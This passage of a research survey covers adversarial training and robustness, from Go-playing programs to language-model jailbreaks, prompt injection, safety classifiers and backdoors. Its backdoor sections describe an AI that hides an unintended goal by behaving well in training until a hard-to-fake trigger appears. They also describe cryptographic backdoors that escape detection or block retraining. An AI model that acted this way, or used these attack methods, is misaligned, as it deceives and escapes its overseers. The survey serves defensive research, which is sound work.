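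After Wu's defence, the original attack never beat the retrained program, but new variants did. The defence also left KataGo open to the gift attack, in which it needlessly gives up two stones. KataGo then needs to recapture a stone, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids it. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack and from a newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Another cyclic adversary still won 75% of its games against the May 2024 version with 4,096 visits.

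In the nine-round experiment, each new version of the program soon beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games with 256 visits. With enough search, it also beat nearly all the earlier adversaries. But each new adversary found another cyclic attack that differed slightly, for example in the size of the group inside the ring, and that a human can defend against in much the same way as the others. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer stressed that the separately trained adversary and the one that beat the transformer both still used cyclic attacks. Nine rounds of examples had therefore not taught the program a general defence that amateurs learn easily.

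The same experiment shows how a failed attack can mislead a developer. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096, and further training did not help. If this had been the only test, the program would have seemed nearly secure at 4,096 visits, but the adversary from the last round won 59% of games against it at that setting.

Extra search protected the defended programs more than it protected the original, which still lost 72% of games to the first adversary when it used ten million visits per move. But the nine-round version was weaker in ordinary play, and with equal search it lost 66% of games to the undefended 2022 program.

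Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes little computation. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. They suggest that a Go program might become fully robust if methods that use less computation could supply a large enough variety of attacks. They also suggest changing how the program learns, since self-play against an identical opponent may never expose some weaknesses.

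### How the final attackers compare

The three experiments differ in what an attacker could search, how reliably a developer could recognise a failure, and how strong the final attacker was.

| | Scenes | Stories | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | 13 to 69 numbers | Any four sentences | Any legal sequence of moves |
| Failure check | Exact and automatic | Human judgement | Exact result, with human judgement of the blunder |
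| Attackers in training | 16 small searches against a changing network | Contractors, later with a rewriting tool | Known positions, or a new adversary each round |
| Final attackers | A larger search, plus failures from other networks | The same methods, then a researcher looking for blatant failures | Adversaries trained against the finished program |
| Result | Worst-case error 3.15 times lower than with ordinary training | Twice as long to find a failure | New attackers won 27% to 91% of games |

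Go requires human judgement because even an excellent program can lose to a stronger one. Tseng and colleagues count a loss as a failure of robustness if an ordinary skilled player, without hindsight, could have taken over at some point and reliably done much better. Losses to the cyclic and gift attacks clearly meet this test.

The size of the search space alone doesn't explain the results. Even if each number describing a scene can take only ten values, Chair-Simple has $10^{13}$ scenes and Chair-Full has $10^{69}$, while sixty words of text allow about $10^{282}$ sequences. No attacker covered more than a tiny part of any of these spaces. Even the pooled attack's 50 million queries would cover only 0.0005% of the smallest one. Attackers succeeded because they had feedback to guide them, such as the classifier's score for a story or the result of a game.

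An exact failure check helps because it makes training examples easy to produce. Simple-PAT trained each network on 5.12 million correctly labelled scenes, while Redwood had fewer than 20,000 examples from its three rounds of attack. But easily obtained, accurate feedback isn't enough, because Go programs also got exact results from millions of games and remained easy to beat.

The strength of the final attacker matters most for interpreting the results. Redwood measured the doubling in search time with the same kind of attack it had used in training, so the figure may overstate the improvement against other attackers. Nugent and Deng's threefold reduction is better evidence because their final search was much stronger than the one they used in training. In both the Chair-Full and Go experiments, a defence that had looked strong looked much weaker against a better attacker.

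Many failures occurred in several models. Scenes that fooled one network often fooled others, and attacks on Redwood's final classifier also worked on its earlier versions. The original Go adversary won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer, which it had never played in training. A developer can therefore test a new model with little effort on failures found in other models, as Nugent and Deng did, but this only helps with failures that an earlier search has found.

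## Adversarial training of language models

Redwood's classifier had to recognise one kind of event in a short story, but a chatbot has to refuse dangerous requests however someone words them. Its allowed set is therefore every possible prompt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer forbids, such as giving instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party tries to make the model act against the user. For example, a hostile web page might cause an agent booking a flight to send the user's private files to a stranger.

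Searching for failures is harder in text than in images. PGD works on images because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, but a text search has to replace whole tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. GCG, a widely used search algorithm, queries the model about 256,000 times to produce one string of 20 tokens.

Failures are also harder to recognise in language models than in image classifiers, because a test image has a correct label, while a chatbot can refuse or comply in many ways. Researchers therefore usually use another language model to judge the answers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, for which the judge detects the unwanted behaviour. The judge is also a neural network, and an attack may fool it instead of the model under test, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

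### Training on attacked prompts

The oldest method is red-teaming, in which people attack a model and the developer trains it on their successes, as Redwood did. Developers now also use language models as attackers. OpenAI trained one called GPT-Red and tested it on prompt-injection scenarios unlike those in its training. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found the opposite. An automated search succeeded in 69% of selected scenarios, while people in a contest succeeded in all of them. However, the contest had more than 500 participants, and a scenario counted as broken if at least one of them succeeded.

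A program can also search for a new attack during training, as PGD does for images. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, describe an objective that Mazeika and colleagues had introduced for this purpose:

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big]$$

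Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ a refusal, $\hat y$ a harmful answer, and $\delta$ the change to the prompt that makes $\hat y$ most likely. The first expectation makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The second covers ordinary requests $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$. Without it, the model can reach a low loss by refusing everything.

In Mazeika and colleagues' version, called R2D2, $\delta$ is a string of tokens that GCG finds. This is so expensive that R2D2 updates its attacks only every few training steps. Xhonneux and colleagues instead attack the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts each token before processing it. If $E(v_i)$ is the embedding of token $i$, the adversary may replace it with

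$$E(v_i)+\delta_i \quad\text{where}\quad \|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon$$

The limit on the perturbation, $\varepsilon$, is between 5% and 10% of the average embedding size. Because embeddings can change gradually, ten gradient steps are enough to find an attack. Each attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, and training takes about 1/300 of the computation overall. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also gives the computation needed to find strong prompts as the reason for this approach.

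The drawback is that the perturbations allowed in training no longer match the attacks possible in use. Most of the altered embeddings correspond to no real token, so no user could type them. Training also excludes real attacks that add words to a prompt, because the adversary can shift the embeddings of existing tokens but cannot add tokens. Any resistance to real attacks must therefore come from generalisation.

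Xhonneux and colleagues found that adversarial training on perturbed embeddings made five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters considerably more robust to prompt attacks. On the Zephyr model, PAIR, an attack that uses a second language model to write prompts, succeeded 10% of the time after embedding training and 40% after R2D2. A version of Phi-3-mini trained with a related loss resisted all three main attacks on every prompt. But each test had only 40 harmful requests, so by the rule of three the true success rate of each attack could still be about 7%. After the basic embedding training, PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral. When they fine-tuned the Gemma model on the same data without perturbing the embeddings, it gained no robustness, so the perturbations were responsible for the improvement.

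Models could also learn the style of the training data. The harmful requests in the dataset were mostly commands, and after training, the R2D2 model refused the harmless command "Tell me a story" but answered a politely phrased dangerous request. The embedding-trained models showed the same tendency, though they refused far fewer harmless requests. Standard tests of ability had missed R2D2's needless refusals because they did not use the chat format that real users see.

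### How robustness changes with scale

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how model size and computation affect robustness. They mostly used classification tasks, such as recognising spam, because these have exact answers and even tiny models do well on them. They built classifiers from ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several Qwen2.5 models, with up to 14 billion. Each attack added tokens to an input and succeeded if it changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

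Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

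Adversarial training had a clearer effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of 1,000 attacked and unaltered examples. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more total computation, because each round required more.

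The robustness transferred better to some new attacks than to others. Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. When the added tokens appeared nine-tenths of the way through the input instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted the attack. The spam classifiers had become robust to tokens added near where they had appeared in training, which is much less useful than robustness to tokens added anywhere.

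To compare attackers with defenders, Howe and colleagues asked how much computation $A$ an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent $C$ on adversarial training. Over the range they tested, the relationship was roughly

$$A \propto C^{s} \quad\text{with}\quad s<1$$

For a model of fixed size, doubling the training compute therefore less than doubles the compute needed for an attack. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much compute to double the attacker's. The attacker had this advantage at every model size. But larger models took more compute to attack for a given amount of training, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending.

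The slope $s$ compares growth rates, not total compute. A defender trains the model once, whereas an attacker in this study had to spend compute on every input, because GCG searched for a separate attack on each. A low-compute attack that worked on many inputs would remove that advantage for the defender. Howe and colleagues note that training with attacks that need less compute, such as those on embeddings, might improve the slope. Their results come mainly from small classifiers, so the prediction about very large models is speculative.

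### Classifiers trained on generated attacks

A developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged and train separate classifiers to block dangerous conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers did this at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution, and used a language model without safety training to generate requests and answers on those topics. Other programs translated and reworded this text, and a language model turned some of it into new jailbreaks based on descriptions of known ones. The researchers trained one classifier on this data to check the user's input and another to check the chatbot's answer as the chatbot wrote it.

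The aim was to prevent *universal jailbreaks*, which work on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. An untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs many correct answers, so an attack that only occasionally produces one is much less useful. A universal jailbreak is a narrower worst case than any harmful answer to any prompt.

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would make a protected Claude model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 active participants spent roughly 4,700 hours trying. No reported jailbreak got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The most successful attempts mainly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading, for example by eliciting long answers that scored points without being very useful.

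These classifiers were too strict for real use because they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Compared with using no classifiers, an improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and about 24% to the compute needed to run the model. On a fixed set of generated attacks about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%, but the red-teamers had not attacked this version.

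Later testing found attacks that worked because neither classifier examined the whole conversation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each answer together with the request. To reduce computation, they then added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to a more accurate classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that takes the chatbot's internal activations as input.

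The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost, relative to the first system | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
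| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost certainly fell, but the fall in vulnerabilities is less certain. If the final system were no better than the first, 198,000 queries would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The queries also weren't independent, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in almost a million queries, which is better evidence of improvement than the last row alone.

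Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of red-teaming. The paid red-teamers found none for the earlier two-stage system either, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find them, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model much less capable. Two of the attacks on the first system reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a better one might reduce accuracy less.

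### Published defences under adaptive attack

Many published defences had reported attack success rates near zero when tested against fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve of these defences with adaptive attacks. Some of these attacks used programs that proposed a prompt, measured how well it worked and tried to improve it. The researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computation.

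| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% for one; the other bypassed in every case |

Fixed attacks on MetaSecAlign, one of the trained defences, succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for tool-using agents. Adaptive attacks on the same kind of task succeeded 96% of the time. The fixed attacks measured how well the model resisted those particular prompts and gave almost no information about the worst case.

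These results are strong evidence against training on a fixed collection of attacks, but weaker evidence against adversarial training in Mądry and colleagues' sense, which generates new attacks at every step. Nasr and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that only training with new attacks at every step has produced meaningful robustness, and only for the space of attacks it searches. They did not retest the embedding-trained models or Anthropic's classifiers. They also did not set out to measure how much effort it took to break each defence, so a defence that made attacks take a hundred times as much effort would still count as broken.

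### Success rates and the number of attempts

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, but these rates are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeded with probability $p$ and attempts were independent, as random tests are, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^k$. The table compares this formula with reported results for prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6, which was tested operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Anthropic's system card. Only these last two models are directly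 comparable, because the other tests differ.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

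Success grows with the number of attempts, but more slowly than the formula predicts. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts mostly break the easy ones again. The hard scenarios may be secure, or they may take thousands of attempts to break. Finding out which requires either a longer search or a method of forecasting failures from small tests.

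The success of attacks depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, while an adaptive attacker succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 had a low success rate when they came directly through the chat and a higher one when they came through tools and outside content.

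Safeguards around the model also help. Anthropic tested browser agents against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. For Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards. These are shares of all attacks, so they don't show how many environments had at least one successful attack. With 200 attempts on Opus 4.6's graphical interface, safeguards reduced the chance of a breach only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

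The best result so far is for Opus 5, which had no successful attacks against it in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule of three, this is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, even against attackers of the same strength. The article also notes that OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

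### General robustness or familiar attacks

These results could mean that robustness is rising steadily. On the same benchmark, designed by the outside security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell by almost two-thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. A model can improve such a score by refusing more often, but OpenAI says that Astra also makes fewer unnecessary refusals.

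The improvement is not universal, however. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded almost as often against GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%) as against GPT-5.5 (20.8%). They succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, more than eight times the rate for Opus 5. Newer and more capable models are therefore not automatically robust, which agrees with what Howe and colleagues found for models without adversarial training.

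Adversarially trained models resist some attacks they were not trained on, but not all. Embedding training protected models against real prompts outside the set allowed in training, and training against GCG protected classifiers against BEAST. But the protection failed when the added tokens were moved to the start of the input, and a polite request got past the R2D2 model. AISI likewise describes adversarial training as important for removing worst-case behaviour but liable to generalise poorly.

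A test can separate the two readings only if its attackers are new and can adapt to the finished model. Fixed benchmarks do not meet these conditions, and 15 attempts give attackers little room to adapt. The long red-teaming of Anthropic's classifiers comes closer. It supports a moderate version of the first reading, in which training has made the most serious jailbreaks much harder to find but has not eliminated them. Attackers who were stronger than the paid red-teamers still broke the two-stage system.

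The extra effort required of attackers protects a model more when the defender can see their attempts. Someone attacking a chatbot through a company's website may have to send thousands of suspicious requests, which gives the company a chance to notice and close the account. An attacker with a private copy of an openly available model can search for a working attack without being seen. Prompt injections can also be reused, because a malicious web page that works against one user's agent may work against many others.

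## Failures behind triggers that a search cannot find

The attackers in the last two sections usually had feedback, such as a classifier's score, that showed whether they were getting closer to success. Some failures give no such feedback. They depend on a trigger, a rare input feature that switches a model from normal to unwanted behaviour, and an almost correct trigger may have no effect.

### A trigger that is easy to check and hard to produce

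Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody had found the primes when he proposed the example. In it, a model behaves well unless its input contains those primes. The model can check any pair of numbers with one multiplication, but an adversary must factor RSA-2048 to cause the failure. Similarly, checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is much quicker than finding the factors of 8,051. Trying possible factors of RSA-2048 one at a time could take about $10^{308}$ attempts, and the faster methods known to the public are still far too slow.

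Gradients don't help the adversary either, because a guess with even one wrong digit gives the wrong product, and the model then behaves exactly as it would without the guess. The adversary finds no failures, so adversarial training has nothing to train on. But the failure can still happen in use. Somebody may one day factor RSA-2048 and publish the factors, which could then reach the model through a web page.

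In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger explained why a model might have such a trigger without anyone planting it. Suppose a capable model has a goal its developer did not intend, and behaves well in training so that training does not change the goal. The model would then need evidence that training is over, ideally evidence the developer cannot fake. Any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy would work. If the trigger were a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, the adversary could not even show that a triggering input exists. A date is a much weaker trigger, because a tester can write "2030" in a prompt.

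### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

The RSA-2048 model is a thought experiment, but cryptographers have proved that people can build models with similar properties. A backdoor is a trigger that somebody deliberately puts into a model, together with the behaviour it causes. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could keep a secret key and use it to alter any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

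Formally, the dishonest trainer produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a key. Given the key and any input $x$, a second program finds a nearby input $x'$ with the opposite classification:

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained classifier with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In the black-box version, the program can only send inputs to the classifier and see its outputs. In the white-box version, it can also read every parameter.

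The black-box theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. These functions are enough to build digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign messages, but anyone with the matching public key can check a signature. The dishonest trainer adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature, and it flips the classifier's decision if the signature is valid.

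Without the secret key, finding an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ would require forging a signature. Even someone who can read all the parameters cannot feasibly do this, although they might recognise the signature checker and so know that there is a backdoor. If signatures have 256 bits and each message has one valid signature, a random input sets off the backdoor about once in $10^{77}$ tries. The backdoor therefore adds almost nothing to the average loss, yet every input has a nearby version that the classifier gets wrong.

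The white-box theorem applies to a few simple training methods. One of them, random Fourier features, draws random vectors $g_i$ and numbers $b_i$, then learns only the weights $w_i$:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

A dishonest trainer can run this method on the correct data and tamper only with the random vectors. The trainer picks a secret vector $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot k$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses the sign of the sum and therefore the classification. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient program can distinguish these vectors from honestly drawn ones if certain problems about lattices (high-dimensional grids) are hard. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same problems.

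This result also limits tests of robustness. Suppose a training method of this kind always produced perfectly robust classifiers. A fast test that passed these classifiers and failed every backdoored copy would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. If the bank doesn't trust whoever trained the model, it can't establish that the model is robust by running a fast test on it.

The theorem shows that a malicious trainer can build such a backdoor, but it is not evidence that an honest trainer would build one by accident. Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, which anyone may be able to find, these backdoors need a key. They also need much smaller changes to the input. In Goldwasser and colleagues' comparison, ordinary adversarial examples need changes of size about $\sqrt d$ for inputs with $d$ dimensions, while a backdoor needs about $d^{\epsilon}$ for some small $\epsilon$. With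 $d = 10{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, these sizes are 100 and 10, ignoring constants.

### What poisoned data can install

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who chooses a secret rule for which inputs are triggers and installs it by labelling training examples according to that rule. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

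Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add the results, and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Random guessing would be right half the time.

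| Secret rule | Attacker's model, training examples | Attacker's model, new examples | Defender's model, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90% to 94% | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Weighted sum | 82% to 87% | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised most of the training examples but learned nothing that worked on new ones. This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can't install that kind of rule.

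The theorem assumes that the defender has examples of triggers, which a developer facing the RSA-2048 model lacks. An attacker would need inputs that contain the factors to install that trigger through labelled examples, and a defender with one of those inputs would have the trigger. But the theorem does not cover a trigger that a capable model creates itself using a general ability to multiply, or attackers who write the parameters directly. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

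A defender could also try to flag the trigger when it arrives instead of searching for it in advance. Kaneko summarises a 2025 paper by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues on this problem, in which the attacker directly chooses a backdoored function from a known class. If functions in the class are efficiently learnable, an efficient defence exists. But under a cryptographic assumption about hiding how a program works, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits.

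### Training without the trigger

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested adversarial training on a language model with a backdoor. The model behaved harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024, a trigger that anyone could produce (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*). Adversarial training often failed to remove the backdoor and could even strengthen it. Training on other failures may therefore leave a backdoor in place, but because the researchers had planted this one, the experiment did not show that ordinary training creates them.

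In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) reported a similar effect in Llama-2-7b-chat, an openly available language model. They planted eight keywords that each triggered a nonsense reply, then trained the model on data without the keywords. In some runs, this training made the nonsense replies more likely when a keyword appeared. This happened both with adversarial training and with random changes to the model's activations, so the adversary was not necessarily the cause.

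A malicious trainer can even block later training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be turned into another of similar size that gives the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. The method is like storing three copies of a number and using the middle value. Changing any one copy has no effect, so the gradient for each copy is zero and gradient descent changes none of them. A developer would probably notice that training changed nothing, but would still have to find another way to remove the backdoor.

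### Describing the failure instead of producing it

Christiano's proposed answer is to give the adversary an easier task. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe a class of inputs on which the model would behave badly, such as "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely such an input is and how likely the model is to misbehave on it. Hubinger turned this into a penalty for the model. For any description $\alpha$,

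$$P(\text{bad}) \;\ge\; P(\alpha)\,P(\text{bad}\mid\alpha)$$

and the adversary looks for the description that makes the right-hand side largest. If one input in ten million contains the factors and the model misbehaves on 90% of those, the product is $9\times10^{-8}$, or nine expected failures in a hundred million inputs. Multiplying by $P(\alpha)$ keeps the adversary from winning with far-fetched situations that will almost never occur.

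The description "any input" would make the two sides equal, but the overseer would then have to judge the model's entire behaviour at once. A narrow description makes the question easier, but the overseer still can't answer it by running the model, because nobody has the factors of RSA-2048. The overseer has to examine the model's internal workings instead. If the model contains the digits of RSA-2048 and a circuit that compares them with a product, the overseer can ask what the model does when the comparison succeeds.

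Hubinger's overseer is a person assisted by copies of the model and by tools for interpreting networks. The overseer needs to consider only conditions the model can check, because no others can change the model's behaviour. An opaque model counts as risky by default, so a model passes only if the overseer can see enough to rule out bad behaviour. Hubinger considered this requirement the most critical, because developers must then find a model that is both highly capable and highly transparent. AISI still lists relaxed adversarial training as a possible alternative to ordinary adversarial training, and asks whether it can reliably remove backdoors from poisoned data.

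### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a version that developers can run today. The adversary changes the model's internal activations directly, without looking for an input or a description. Let $f_\theta$ be the early layers of a network, which turn an input into activations, and $g_\theta$ the later layers, which turn activations into an output. Casper and colleagues minimise

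$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The attacks on word embeddings in the previous section are the special case where $f_\theta$ only converts tokens into lists of numbers. LAT does not estimate $P(\alpha)$, but it limits the size of the change to $\varepsilon$, which keeps the adversary from choosing wildly unrealistic activations.

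In Casper and colleagues' version, the adversary makes the correct output less likely in whatever way it can. Sheshadri and colleagues instead have the adversary aim for a particular kind of harmful answer. One of their training steps works as follows:

1. Run a prompt through the model and use PGD to find the change to its activations that makes a harmful answer most likely. The adversary may change four layers, spaced evenly through the network, but only at the positions of the prompt.
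2. Keep that change in place and update the parameters so that a safe answer becomes more likely and the harmful one less likely.
3. Train on ordinary conversations as well, or penalise any change in the model's answers to them.

Suppose a model has one internal signal $h$, which is 0 on ordinary inputs and 3 when the trigger is present. The model misbehaves when $wh$ exceeds 1, and $w$ starts at 1. An adversary that searches over inputs never finds the trigger, so $h$ stays at 0 and training leaves $w$ at 1. A latent adversary that can change $h$ by up to 3 can set it to 3 without the trigger. Training then lowers $w$ to one third, so the trigger stops working. But if the limit is 2, training can stop once $w$ reaches one half, and the trigger still works because $3\times\tfrac12$ is 1.5. The developer has to choose the limit without knowing how strongly the trigger affects the activations.

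### Results on backdoors and jailbreaks

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in three kinds of model, then trained each on clean data. For image classifiers, they measured how well each method combined ordinary accuracy with resistance to the triggers. When the trigger was a patch pasted on the image, latent adversarial training (LAT) produced a 68% larger improvement than adversarial training on pixels. When it was a natural feature of the photograph, the difference was only 1.5%. On Redwood's injury-detection task, LAT's advantage over training on altered embeddings was about 1%. In the language model, LAT removed the backdoors better with one training dataset and worse with the other, although the eight trigger keywords were the same.

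Sheshadri and colleagues got much larger gains by targeting a known kind of harm. They used five language models in which other researchers had planted keywords that triggered compliance with harmful requests. They fine-tuned each model to prefer harmless answers, with and without LAT, and never used the real keywords in training. The table shows the safety scores a separate model gave the answers for four of the triggers, where higher is better.

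| Trigger | Trigger present, before | Trigger present, after fine-tuning | Trigger present, after fine-tuning with LAT | No trigger, after fine-tuning with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

LAT reduced scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with fine-tuning alone. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. That claim goes beyond their evidence, because they didn't test the *Sleeper Agents* models, used only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and knew roughly what the backdoor would make the model do. After LAT, answers still scored lower with the trigger than without it. An odd string in the prompt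 might lower the score by itself, but the gap could also mean that part of the backdoor remained.

For jailbreaks, they applied LAT together with attacks on embeddings to Llama-3-8B. In the table, "refusal training" means training on harmful requests without an adversary.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
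| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Success of PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success when the attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success of GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Success of GCG with many examples of compliance in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The combined method made every attack less successful and slightly reduced the model's general knowledge. But there are no results for embedding attacks alone on this model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from LAT. These were also standard attacks, and Nasr and colleagues have shown that such tests can be a poor guide to how a defence performs against an attacker who adapts to it. Sheshadri and colleagues themselves got past the defence by presenting a dangerous request as a question about school history.

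They hoped that LAT would remove the mechanisms behind harmful behaviour, not just suppress it. In one test, they trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retrained each model for up to 20 steps on the same two examples of the forgotten material. Retraining recovered an average of 75% of the lost performance after ordinary unlearning and 60% after unlearning with LAT. Most of the knowledge was therefore still in the models, or at least very easy to restore.

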